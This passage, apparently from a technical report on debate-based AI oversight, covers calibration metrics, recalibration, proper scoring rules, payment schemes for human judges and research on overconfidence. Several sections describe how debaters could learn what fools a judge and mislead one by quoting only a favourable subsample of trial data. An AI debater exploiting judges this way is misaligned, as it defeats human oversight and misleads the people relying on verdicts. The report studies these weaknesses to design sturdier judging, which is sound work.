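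Rossellini and colleagues propose cutoff calibration error as a compromise. For a given range of reports, the error is the sum of outcomes minus reports within that range, divided by the total number of subclaims, ignoring the sign. The measure is the largest error across all ranges. For Judge B the worst range contains only the 95% reports. If those reports were calibrated, 57 of the sixty subclaims would have been true, but 51 were, so the error is 6/100, or 0.06. The guarantee for decisions covers only comparisons with rules under which a higher report never makes acceptance less likely. Rossellini and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast is between 20% and 50%.

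Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, object that this restriction relies on a hard-to-verify assumption about the forecaster's errors. They also prove that some restriction is unavoidable. If a thousand reports are all different, someone with hindsight can change each one to 0 or 1 to match what happened, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster seems to have wasted information, however large the sample. They propose that the decision-maker round the reports before acting on them. Their measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss (SCDL), sets the coarseness of the rounding according to the size of the error. In their experiments, SCDL still tracked the losses from bad decisions in cases where cutoff calibration error did not.

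| Measure | Guarantee for decisions | Reports needed to halve the estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| ECE on continuous reports | Full | No number is enough in general |
| Distance from calibration | None | 4 times as many |
| Cutoff calibration error | Against sensible rules only | 4 times as many |
| ECE in bins | Full, if users round too | 8 times as many |
| SCDL | Full, if users round too | Slightly more than 4 times as many |

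*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) adds another candidate, rankECE, and argues that it is testable and actionable. These rates describe how fast the error shrinks, not its initial size. For cutoff calibration error, Rossellini and colleagues prove a margin of about 22 divided by the square root of the number of reports, at 95% confidence. A margin of 0.1 would require about 50,000 reports, although the real error is probably much smaller than the proven limit.

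Most of this matters more for AI estimators and model judges, which can give any number between 0 and 1, than for people. When a judge has only eleven possible answers, ordinary ECE is testable and actionable, provided the judge has used each answer often enough.

### Over-extremity and a general lean

ECE shows how large a judge's errors are but not which way they go. The linear-in-log-odds model describes the direction with two numbers. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes about 1.39 and 20% becomes −1.39. The model assumes a straight line on this scale:

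log-odds of being true = α × log-odds of the report + β.

A perfectly calibrated judge has α = 1 and β = 0. If α is between 0 and 1, the reports are too extreme, and if it is above 1, they are too cautious. At α = 0 the reports carry no information, and below 0 the claims given higher probabilities are less likely to be true. A negative β means that the judge's probabilities are generally too high, and a positive β means that they are generally too low.

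For Judge B, α is about 0.69 and β about −0.29, so B is over-extreme and leans towards yes. The fitted line implies that about 43% of subclaims would be true if B rated them at 50%, and about 66% if B rated them at 80%. B never reported either probability, and these estimates are guesses, since a straight line can fit any two points exactly. The data from the judge with 200 subclaims provide a better test. The best fit has α near 0.6 and β near 0, but even with that much data, the 95% confidence interval for α runs from about 0.4 to 0.8.

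Real judges can be much more extreme than either of these. Hegeman and colleagues asked novices to classify images of white blood cells, and the novices' average α was about 0.28 at the start. With that slope and no bias toward either answer, a judge who reports 95% would be right only about 70% of the time.

The fitted line can be used to correct the judge's future reports. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) cites several earlier studies in which recalibration by a fitted curve made human forecasts more accurate.

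Isotonic regression and Platt scaling are alternatives to the linear-in-log-odds model. Isotonic regression fits the best step function that never decreases, and Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve by logistic regression on the reports. Rossellini and colleagues prove that isotonic regression drives cutoff calibration error towards zero as the data grow. They also construct a case in which Platt scaling never reaches calibration, even with unlimited data, because it cannot fit the shape of the true curve. The linear-in-log-odds model has the same weakness because its shape is also fixed. However, it has only two parameters to estimate, which helps when a judge has assessed a few hundred subclaims rather than a hundred thousand.

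### When one judge is better for every decision

After recalibration, judges differ only in how well their reports separate true subclaims from false ones. Resolution is one summary of this, but it can be misleading. Hegeman and colleagues give an example with two perfectly calibrated sources, called Judges C and D here. Half of the subclaims they assess are true. C says 0% for a sixth of the subclaims, 100% for another sixth, and 50% for the rest. D says about 21% for half of them and 79% for the other half. Both judges have a resolution of exactly 1/12.

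Suppose a reader accepts a subclaim whenever its reported probability is above a threshold t, gaining 1 − t if it is true and losing t if it is false. With a threshold of 25%, the reader gains an average of 0.29 per subclaim from C's reports and 0.27 from D's. With a threshold of 50%, the reader gains 0.08 from C's and 0.14 from D's. Accepting the many subclaims that C puts at 50% gains an average of 0.25 each at the lower threshold and nothing at the higher one.

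The choice of scoring formula can reverse a ranking in the same way. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters. The first does at least as well as the second on the Brier score but worse under another proper scoring rule (a formula that rewards honest reports).

The statistician David Blackwell worked out in 1951 when such reversals are impossible. One judge is Blackwell more informative than another if that judge's recalibrated reports are at least as good for every decision. With yes-or-no subclaims, this holds when the first judge's recalibrated reports are a mean-preserving spread of the second's, meaning that they have the same average but are further apart. In effect, the first judge splits the second's groups into more likely and less likely subclaims. Judge A has a single group at 60%, and B splits it into groups at 85% and 22.5%,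 so B is Blackwell more informative than A. Neither C nor D is a spread of the other, so which of them is better depends on the decision.

The comparison holds only for recalibrated reports. If the threshold is 70%, a reader who relies on A accepts nothing, while a reader who relies on B accepts sixty subclaims and gains 51 × 0.3 − 9 × 0.7 = 9. At a threshold of 90%, a reader who takes B's 95% at face value accepts the same sixty and gets 51 × 0.1 − 9 × 0.9 = −3, which is worse than relying on A. A reader who corrects B's 95% to 85% accepts none of them and loses nothing.

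### Repairing a debate judge

A debate judge needs resolution first, because a recalibration curve can repair calibration but cannot add resolution. Recalibration lowers B's Brier score to 0.14625 and leaves A's at 0.24. Foster and Hart call the score that remains after perfect recalibration the refinement score. It is the lowest score achievable by assigning new probabilities to the judge's existing groups, and the same new probabilities are best under every proper scoring rule. Improving on A's 0.24 would require new information, such as from another judge or a second look at the trials.

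The protocols also depend on resolution. In prover-estimator debate with ρ = 4 and three rounds of splitting, the honest prover's guarantee disappears if the judge's final reports on true subclaims are more than about 1.6 points too low. B gives 95% to most of the true subclaims, which is already five points too low, and recalibration lowers this to 85%, which is fifteen points too low. The recalibrated reports better reflect how often B is right, but they hurt the honest prover. A judge who could tell the 51 true subclaims in the 95% group from the nine false ones would help.

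Recalibration also has to be based on whether the subclaims are true. If the curve is fit to other raters' answers, every judge's recalibrated estimates will match the raters rather than the truth, as Vera's did. Recalibration requires many subclaims with known answers, because estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more trials, according to Hegeman and colleagues.

The harder condition is that the bias has to stay the same. Foster and Hart describe a simple method that updates continuously. Each time the judge says 95%, the method replaces that number with the share of the judge's earlier 95% subclaims that turned out to be true. Over time, for the Brier score and other sufficiently smooth scoring rules, this does about as well as the best fixed correction chosen in hindsight, whatever the outcomes are. But the best fixed correction may be poor. Suppose 85% of the first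 500 subclaims to which a judge gives 95% are true. The debaters then learn what fools this judge, and only 15% of the next 500 are true. The corrected probability is still 85% when the change comes, and it falls only to 50% by the end, even though the judge's 95% is by then evidence against a subclaim.

Debaters have a strong incentive to cause such a change. It would make sense to choose judges by their resolution on subclaims from real debates, and to refit the curve on new subclaims after each round of debater training.

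## Scoring rules and payments that reward honest reports

A recalibration curve can't correct for a judge whose motives change, such as one who understates their confidence only when colleagues are watching. Forecasters and economists have tried to remove such motives with proper scoring rules, which give a judge the best expected score for reporting honestly.

### Why honesty is best under the Brier score

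Suppose a judge believes that a subclaim has probability p of being true and reports r. The Brier score is then (1 − r)² or r², depending on whether the subclaim is true, and the judge expects a penalty of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The judge's report has no effect on p(1 − p). The other term, (r − p)², is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so the judge does best only by reporting honestly. The algebra is the same as in Murphy's decomposition, with the judge's belief in place of the frequency.

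Some sensible-looking rules reward dishonest reports. Suppose a judge who reports probability r earns r dollars if the subclaim is true and 1 − r dollars if it is false. A judge who believes the probability is 60% expects to earn 52 cents by reporting 60% and 60 cents by reporting 100%. Under this linear rule, anyone whose belief is above 50% maximizes their expected payment by reporting 100%.

The logarithmic rule is proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace it back to 1952. The score is ln r for a true subclaim and ln(1 − r) for a false one, and higher is better. The expected score, p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), rises until r reaches p and then falls. The two rules treat extreme reports very differently. For a judge who believes 90%, the expected losses from misreporting are:

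| Report | Loss under the quadratic (Brier) rule | Loss under the logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.0100 | 0.037 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.021 |
| 99% | 0.0081 | 0.144 |
| 100% | 0.0100 | Unlimited |

The quadratic and logarithmic rules measure losses in different units, so losses can be compared only within each rule. If a judge believes a subclaim is 90% likely to be true, reporting 99% adds slightly less expected loss than reporting 80% under the quadratic rule, but about four times as much under the logarithmic rule. The logarithmic rule is awkward for payments because its losses have no upper limit, and nobody can collect an unlimited loss from a judge.

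### All the proper rules at once

There is a recipe for every proper rule. Take a convex function G, one whose graph never bends downwards, with slope G′. Pay the judge

G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) if the subclaim is true, and G(r) − rG′(r) if it is false.

A judge who believes p and reports r expects a payment of G(r) + (p − r)G′(r), which is the height at p of the tangent to the convex curve G at r. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above it, so the expected payment cannot exceed G(p), which is what an honest report gives. If the curve has no straight stretches, every other report has a lower expected payment. Setting G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p) gives the quadratic rule, which pays 1 minus the Brier score, and G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) gives the logarithmic rule.

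Conversely, every proper rule comes from a convex function in this way, apart from some irregular cases. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy with the first general result of this kind, in 1956. Savage developed the idea in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous version.

Healy's lectures on experimental economics, *ExpEcon Methods* (2026), present Savage's idea as a menu of bets. Suppose the menu has three options: the full prize if the subclaim is true, the full prize if it is false, or 75% of the prize either way. A judge who cares only about average earnings bets on the subclaim if their belief is above 75%, bets against it if their belief is below 25%, and otherwise takes the sure payment. Adding more bets narrows these ranges until every belief has its own best bet.

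### How much honesty is worth

The incentive to report honestly is weak. A judge who believes 90% but reports 100% lowers their expected score by 0.01, which is worth 8 cents if a perfect score pays $8.

The reward for doing the work is also small. In the previous section, Judge B had a Brier score of 0.1525, and Judge A, who always said 60%, scored 0.24. If a perfect score pays $8, B earns about 70 cents more than A per subclaim. If B spends twenty minutes reading each trial and A spends none, B earns an extra $2.10 per hour of reading.

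Proper scoring rules differ in how strongly they reward a judge for gathering information before reporting. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (2020) models a judge who must predict the next flip of a coin with an unknown bias, and who can first flip it any number of times at a fixed cost per flip. In this model, every proper rule gives the judge reason to report honestly what the flips suggest, but some rules make it worthwhile to pay for more flips.

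The more sharply G curves at a given probability, the more a small misreport there reduces the expected payment. Healy shows that keeping payments between zero and a fixed prize limits the total curvature. The quadratic rule spreads this curvature evenly, and any other rule within the same limits gives a weaker incentive than the quadratic rule at some probability.

An uneven rule, which penalizes errors near certainty more heavily, might be better for a protocol in which errors of a point or two there matter. Suppose every report r below 90% counts as 90%, and the judge receives 1 − (1 − r)²/0.19 of the prize for a true subclaim and (1 − r²)/0.19 for a false one. These payments still lie between zero and the full prize, but a judge who believes 90% and says 100% now loses an average of 5.3% of the prize instead of 1%. The drawback is that the judge has no incentive to distinguish 60% from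 85%.

### What gives a judge a reason to misreport

The proof assumes that the judge wants only the highest average payment. Someone who dislikes risk will move their reports towards 50%, because that makes the two possible payments more equal. For example, under the quadratic rule, a judge whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment will report about 83% when their belief is 90%.

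Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, remove the incentive for risk-averse judges to misreport by paying in chances of winning a prize. The organiser draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the judge wins if the squared error of the report is smaller than that number. A report of 90% wins with probability 99% if the subclaim is true and 19% if it is false. There are only two possible payments, so anyone who prefers the larger one should maximise the chance of getting it, however much they dislike risk. To do this, the judge must correctly combine the chance that the subclaim is true with the chance that the draw is then favourable. Hossain and Okui found that the binarized rule outperformed the ordinary quadratic rule, and Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found the same when different people used each rule.

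Paying in chances of winning a prize doesn't remove the incentive to misreport if the judge has a stake in the verdict. Suppose the prize is $8 and a judge who wants the migraine drug to look good values raising a report from 0 to 100% at $1.60, and smaller increases in proportion. The judge's best report is then ten percentage points above their belief. If the full increase is worth $16 to the judge, the best report is 100% whatever they believe. A judge with no stake in the verdict may also misreport if they stand to gain money when a subclaim is true, because a low report insures them against its being false. Healy lists two experiments that looked for this kind of hedging between tasks; one found none and the other found very little.

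A prize for the top score gives judges a reason to misreport their beliefs. Suppose ten judges compete for the best Brier score on a subclaim they all believe has a 90% chance of being true. If they all report 90%, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning. If one judge reports 100% instead, that judge wins whenever the subclaim is true, which they all believe is 90% likely. A contest over many subclaims weakens this incentive, but a judge who is trailing near the end still gains from a gamble.

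Some ways of adjusting scores for difficulty also reward dishonesty. Subtracting a fixed baseline's score is harmless because the judge's report doesn't affect that score. Meteorologists often then divide the improvement by the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery note that this generally makes the score improper, although Murphy showed in 1973 that, for the Brier score, the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible over many forecasts. Paying for a low expected calibration error would be a serious mistake, because Judge A can get a perfect result by saying 60% every time.

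### When explaining the rule makes reports less honest

It is hard to test whether people report their beliefs honestly, because nobody else can see those beliefs. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, got around this by telling people the probability they would be asked to report. In each of ten rounds, students in Pittsburgh learned the chance, such as 3 in 10, that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, and then had to state the probability of red. The binarized rule determined their chance of winning an $8 prize, and the instructions told everyone that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance.

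Groups of about sixty students received different amounts of further information about the rule. One group saw the chance of winning under each urn for each answer they considered. A second also had a calculator that combined the two chances. A third read a short description of the procedure without these numbers, and a fourth learned nothing more. The table gives the percentage of reports that differed from the stated probability.

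| Information about the rule | All rounds | Stated probability 50% | Other probabilities | Other probabilities, moved towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | 41.5 | 24.6 | 52.8 | 28.3 |
| Numbers and calculator | 32.5 | 21.6 | 39.8 | 16.9 |
| Description only | 24.5 | 19.6 | 27.8 | 10.8 |
| None | 21.7 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 5.8 |

Only 15% of the students who saw the numbers gave the correct probability in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those who knew nothing about the rule. When students who saw the numbers misreported, they were off by an average of 17 percentage points. In another group, which saw its chances of winning only after each round, the share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to about 34% in the last two.

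The chances of winning make misreporting look attractive. A student who knows that red has an 80% chance can say 80%, and win with probability 96% if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Saying 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. Gaining 15 points if the urn is blue looks better than losing five if it is red, but red is four times as likely, so the overall chance of winning falls from 84% to 83%. Other proper rules would have the same problem. Healy notes that they all need this imbalance, because honesty is best only if the gain in the unlikely case is exactly offset by the loss in the likely one.

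Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the results, since students' attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported. The wording of the question doesn't fully explain them either. Danz and colleagues asked 162 people to choose one of eleven pairs of chances, without asking for a probability. When red had a 20% chance, about half chose a more even pair than the one that maximised their chance of winning.

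The effect also appeared when people had to form their own beliefs rather than report a known probability. In another experiment, students estimated their chance of having come first in a four-person arithmetic contest. When students were not given numbers about the payment rule, men were 15 points more confident than women who had performed equally well. When they were given the numbers, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. A researcher who had run only the second version would have concluded that men and women differed little in confidence.

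Debate judges may be asked for much finer distinctions than these students were. Danz and colleagues estimate that, for stated probabilities of 20% and 80%, the students' reports moved on average 29% of the way towards 50%. At that rate, a judge who believes a subclaim is 80% likely would report about 71%, an error of about 9 points. In the earlier example of prover-estimator debate, a bias of 1.6 points was enough to remove the honest prover's guarantee.

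### The replies, and what to tell judges

Paul Healy and John Kagel doubt that people misreport on purpose. In *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, they had pairs of students agree on each answer in a chat window, so that they could read the students' reasoning. On an easy question whose correct answer was 60%, 97% of individuals using the binarized rule answered correctly before or after working in pairs, and so did every pair. On a coin flip, 85% of individuals and 93% of pairs answered 50%. Over the whole experiment, 8 of 61 pairs using the binarized rule gave at least one answer that differed from a belief they had stated in the chat.

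Healy and Kagel also tried the linear rule, which rewards exaggeration. On the 60% question, saying 100% would have raised the chance of winning from 52% to 60%, yet every pair whose answer was recorded said 60%. This suggests that many people answer honestly out of habit or a dislike of lying, and that payment has less influence than the theory assumes. Honest answers under a proper rule are therefore weak evidence that the rule produced them.

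Differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results. The Pittsburgh students clicked on a slider and saw payment information next to it, while Healy and Kagel's participants typed a number. Healy and Kagel's online follow-up had about 100 people in each of five groups. They describe it as a robustness test, not an exact replication, and conclude that the results are sensitive to the interface.

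Healy and Kagel recommend a price list. Each of its 100 rows offers a choice between $8 if the subclaim is true and $8 with a fixed chance, which rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. The judge names the row at which to switch from the first option to the second, and a random draw picks the row that determines the payment. Misstating a belief of 90% as 80% means taking the worse option in about ten rows. Judges can see why honesty is best without combining two layers of chance, but the loss from a misreport is half as large as under the binarized rule. Healy and Kagel would explain the list in the instructions, leave payment details off the answer screen, and tell judges that reporting truthfully maximises their expected earnings.

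Price lists may not solve the problem either. They are a version of an older method called BDM. Sun's *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (2022) found that revealing BDM's incentives also increased false reports, because people misunderstood the incentives. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson reviewed the experiments in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024) and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful answers. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several methods online with simply asking people what they thought, and found in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* that the theoretically better methods didn't always produce better data.

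The two camps disagree about the cause but give similar advice, which is to tell judges truthfully that honesty pays and to keep the arithmetic away from where they answer. Danz and colleagues are uncomfortable with hiding the rule entirely, because they think incentives should work even when people understand them. They also question whether people hold exact probabilities, and suggest asking coarser questions with larger consequences for a wrong answer.

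### An honest report can still be wrong

A proper scoring rule removes one reason to misreport, but it doesn't make an honest belief calibrated. Only 85% of the subclaims that Judge B put at 95% were true. If B really believed 95%, reporting 95% gave the best score B could expect. Reporting 85% would have scored better, but B had no way of knowing that.

Foster and Hart show that the score under any proper rule splits into a calibration part and a refinement part, as the Brier score does. A judge paid by any such rule therefore loses money by being miscalibrated. Judges can learn from those losses only if they see their results. B's two possible reports differ by 0.01 in average score, and even with feedback, a judge would need about 200 subclaims to distinguish that difference clearly from chance.

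Healy's lectures describe two students who had to estimate how well other students would know the capital of Australia. They settled on 90%, partly because one of them thought the capital was Sydney, rather than Canberra, and was sure that everyone knew this from *Finding Nemo*. A payment formula that rewards honest reports could not have corrected this mistake.

### A payment scheme for judges of subclaims

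Suppose judges assess 1,000 subclaims from drug reviews, and there is enough money for specialists to check fifty of them against the full trial records. A scheme based on this research could work as follows:

1. Judges receive a fee for their time, whichever debater wins. There is no prize for the best judge.
2. For each subclaim, the judge chooses one of eleven answers, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.
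3. After the judge has answered, the organisers draw 5% of the subclaims by lot, and specialists check those.
4. For each checked subclaim, the judge can win a prize under the binarized quadratic rule.
5. The instructions describe the procedure once and say that an honest answer gives the best chance of winning. The answer screen shows no payment figures.

The quadratic rule suits a scale with eleven answers. Healy shows that quadratic rules are the only proper rules under which the best answer is always the one closest to the judge's belief, so a judge who believes 93% should choose 90%. A protocol that needs finer distinctions near certainty would need a scale with more answers there.

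Because only one subclaim in twenty counts, the prize must be twenty times as large, $160 instead of $8, to keep the average incentive the same. The draw must also not depend on the judge's answers. If specialists checked only subclaims that the judge rated above 50%, and unchecked subclaims paid nothing, a judge who thought a subclaim was 30% likely to be true would do better to report 60%.

When a protocol uses only whether the judge's probability for a subclaim is above a threshold, offering a single row of the price list would be simpler. The judge could choose between $8 if the subclaim is true and a 75% chance of $8. A judge who believes the subclaim is 90% likely to be true would lose $1.20 on average by choosing the 75% chance. Under the quadratic rule with the same prize, that judge would lose about 20 cents on average by reporting 74% instead of 90%.

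Errors by the specialists would change what the judge has reason to report. If specialists miss the flaw in one of every ten flawed trials, a judge who thinks a trial has a 50% chance of being sound should report 55%, because that is the chance that the specialists will pass it. Raising the prize would only strengthen this incentive to predict the specialists' verdict.

The scheme also depends on judges not knowing which subclaims specialists can check. Specialists may be able to use trial records to determine whether staff could foresee the next patient's treatment, but not whether one and a half fewer migraine attacks a month matters to patients. A judge who notices this has no financial reason to take care over the second question, unless the organisers use one of the methods for scoring answers without a known truth.

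## Overconfidence and underconfidence in human judgement

Judges who report honestly can still be wrong about how much they know. In laboratory studies, people are usually too confident on hard questions and often not confident enough on easy ones. Psychologists have argued for decades about why. The answer matters for debate because some of the proposed causes would have a stronger effect when a debater picks the subclaims.

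### The standard task

In the standard task, a researcher asks a question with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. The participant picks an answer and states the probability that it is right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) summarise the typical results in *Reasons for Confidence*. When people say 70%, they are right about 60% of the time, and when they say 90%, about 75% of the time. When they say they are certain, they are wrong about 20% of the time, and they will bet money on those answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues found similar calibration curves for military personnel at the US Defense Intelligence School, employees of a research institute in Oregon and British undergraduates.

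In one exception that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, 150 Israeli students with no special training judged the probability of possible outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and Russia, such as whether he would meet Mao. Their 1,921 estimates were close to perfectly calibrated over most of the scale. The reviewers could not explain why.

A debate judge does a slightly different task, giving a single subclaim a probability between 0 and 100%. A report of 10% is easy to convert to the standard format, as 90% confidence that the subclaim is false, but the conversion can hide a tendency to give probabilities that are too high. Suppose a judge gives 80% to 100 subclaims, of which 60 are true, and 20% to another 100, none of which are true. In the standard format, this judge was 80% confident 200 times and right 160 times, which is perfect calibration, even though the probabilities were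 20 points too high in both groups.

### The hard-easy effect

Overconfidence grows with the difficulty of the questions. Across 16 of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, the share of correct answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People lower their confidence on harder tests, but not by enough. According to *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000), as questions get easier, overconfidence typically turns into underconfidence when people answer about 75% of them correctly.

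Underconfidence on easy questions could also be a problem for debate, because the debaters are supposed to narrow the dispute until the judge faces an easy question. In prover-estimator debate, the honest prover can lose its guarantee if the probabilities reported for true subclaims are even slightly too low.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three things that researchers have called overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate.

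People who overestimate their own performance don't always think they did better than others. Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 quizzes of ten questions each. On the hard quizzes, students averaged 0.71 correct answers but thought they had 1.50. On the easy ones, they averaged 8.86 and thought they had 8.64. Moore and Healy theorize that people have imperfect information about their own scores, so their estimates stay too close to what they expected beforehand. They know even less about other people's scores, so those estimates move even less. Someone who expected five correct answers and got one might guess two for themselves and three for everyone else. They would then be overestimating their own score while wrongly believing they did worse than others, which is called underplacement.

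Overprecision is the kind of overconfidence that matters for reports on subclaims. Moore and Healy point out that on a single two-choice question it is the same as overestimation, because being too sure of an answer means overestimating your chance of being right. Overplacement would matter mainly if organisers chose judges by asking them how good they were compared with others.

### Looking for reasons on one side

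Koriat and colleagues suspected that people settle on an answer and then mostly think of reasons for it. In their first experiment, 68 volunteers answered ten questions in the usual way, then ten more after writing down every reason they could find for and against both options, which took about three minutes per question. Overconfidence fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8. Confidence dropped by about two points, and the share of correct answers rose by four points, although that rise could have been due to chance.

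In the second experiment, participants chose an answer and then wrote only one reason supporting it, one reason against it, or one of each.

| Reasons written | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One for | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| One against | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

None of these drops was statistically significant. Murphy's calibration error did fall significantly, from 0.015 to 0.009, for people who wrote only a reason against their answer. They found this hard, and Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 of the 66 for writing mostly supporting reasons (including them didn't change the conclusion). When people wrote one reason of each kind, the opposing reason often only qualified the supporting one.

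Other researchers have since had trouble reproducing the improvement. Asking judges to write down the best reason against their verdict takes little effort and may help slightly, but a protocol shouldn't depend on it.

In the first experiment, people's confidence correlated strongly (0.66) with how strong they thought their first reason for the chosen answer was, and not at all with the strength of their first reason for the rejected one. This result is more worrying for debate, because a judge who has already picked a side may give opposing reasons too little weight, although having a debate supply those reasons should help.

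### Questions chosen to mislead

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attribute overconfidence to how the questions are chosen. They argue that people answer using cues learned from experience. For example, if only one of two large West German cities had a football team in the top league, that city was the larger one 91% of the time. Someone who had learned this pattern could report about 90% and be well calibrated over all such pairs. But quiz writers favour exceptions to such patterns, so they are more likely to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, than to ask about Berlin and Rome.

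Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 large West German cities at random and asked 80 students in Konstanz which city in each of the 300 possible pairs had more inhabitants. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study.

| | Random city pairs | General-knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 70.8% | 66.7% |
| Share right | 71.7% | 52.9% |
| Share right when certain | 90.8% | 72.4% |

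Overconfidence disappeared on average for the random pairs of cities, though students were still wrong on 9% of the answers they called certain. It came back when Gigerenzer and colleagues picked out 50 city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones, so the change in subject matter wasn't what had made it disappear.

Critics, including Griffin and Tversky, replied that the random questions were easier, so the result was just another instance of the hard-easy effect. Juslin and colleagues reviewed the studies with two-choice questions and found that difficulty alone couldn't account for the difference between random and selected questions. In a second experiment with 97 students, Gigerenzer and colleagues found overconfidence of 2 to 4 points on random city pairs and 14 to 16 points on the general-knowledge questions.

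Warning students about overconfidence made no difference. A prize for the best performance in the group made them slightly more confident but no more accurate. The prize wasn't a fair test of the payment methods in the previous section, because the students weren't told how their performance would be scored.

After each block of 50 questions, the students estimated how many they had got right. Their confidence in individual general-knowledge answers implied about seven more correct answers than they had, but their estimates of the total were off by only about one. They seem to have known from experience that quizzes are tricky, but not to have applied this to individual answers. The same expectation made their estimates about nine too low on the random city pairs. A debate judge's estimate of how many recent verdicts were right might therefore reveal overconfidence that the individual reports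 don't, but only if the judge has a realistic idea of how misleading debates are.

### Random error

Some apparent overconfidence can come from random error in people's reported probabilities rather than from bias. Researchers who group judgements by the objective probability usually find underconfidence, while those who group them by the stated probability usually find overconfidence. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) explains how random error can produce both of these seemingly contradictory results.

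Suppose a judge's private beliefs are perfectly calibrated, but the judge's reports of them are noisy. The judge is 80% sure of 100 subclaims, of which 80 are true, and certain of another 100, all of which are true. When 80% sure, the judge reports 60% or 100% with equal probability, and when certain, 80% or 100% with equal probability. The judge will then say 100% about roughly 100 subclaims, of which about 90 are true, and will look overconfident. But the judge's average report on the subclaims they were certain of will be only about 90%, even though all of them are true, which looks underconfident.

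Noise can also create a hard-easy effect. On the standard scale, which runs from 50% to 100%, someone who is guessing can err only upwards and someone who is certain can err only downwards. Average confidence is therefore too high on very hard tests and too low on very easy ones. Luck adds to the effect. If people know 75% of the answers in a field and always say 75%, they may get 80% right on one quiz and 70% on another. They will look underconfident on the first and overconfident on the second, although their knowledge and confidence haven't changed.

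Juslin and colleagues found that the hard-easy effect almost vanished once they corrected for the ends of the scale and for this kind of luck. They concluded that two-choice quizzes provide very little evidence that people search for reasons in a biased way. *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (Merkle, 2009) shows mathematically that the effect will appear in almost all cases, whatever the type of judge. Finding it in debate judges would therefore reveal little about its cause.

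*Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000) is a critique of Erev and colleagues. For someone relying on a judge's numbers, the answer to the title's question is no. If the subclaims a judge rates at 100% are true only 90% of the time, treating them as certain is a mistake whatever the cause. The cause does affect the remedy, because averaging several reports reduces noise but doesn't correct the error when a misleading question fools everyone. Near the ends of the scale, even noise doesn't cancel out, so the judge in the example would still rate subclaims that are certainly true ten points too low on average.

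### Striking evidence and weak evidence

Juslin and colleagues also list the bias, proposed by Griffin and Tversky in 1992, of relying too much on the strength of evidence and too little on its weight. Strength is how striking the evidence looks, such as the share of patients who improved. Weight is how much the evidence can be trusted, which depends on things like the number of patients.

Suppose a trial puts patients in pairs and gives the migraine drug to one patient in each pair. Before seeing any results, the judge thinks the drug is equally likely to help, so that the treated patient does better in 60% of pairs, or to harm, so that the treated patient does better in 40%. Each win for the drug multiplies the odds that it helps by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each loss divides them by 1.5, so the final odds depend only on the difference between wins and losses.

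| Trial | Pairs the drug won | Wins minus losses | Odds that it helps | Probability that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 of 5 (80%) | 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| Large | 19 of 33 (58%) | 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |

The large trial is better evidence, although the small one looks more impressive. A judge who went by the percentages might report 90% for the small trial and 65% for the large one, and would be overconfident about the small trial and underconfident about the large one.

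A debater can exploit this by choosing what to quote. Suppose the drug won only 16 of the 33 pairs in the large trial, which puts the probability that it helps at 40%. The debater mentions only five pairs from one clinic, where the drug won four. A judge who treats those five as a complete small trial will calculate a probability of 77%, and one who is impressed by the 80% success rate may go higher. The opposing debater can point out the other 28 pairs, but has to persuade the judge that a dull fact about sample size matters more than a striking result.

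Much of the support for this theory came from difficult quiz questions, where Juslin and colleagues would expect apparent overconfidence anyway. Problems like this one are a better test, because researchers can calculate the right answer and average out the noise in many people's reports.

### Questions written to fool someone

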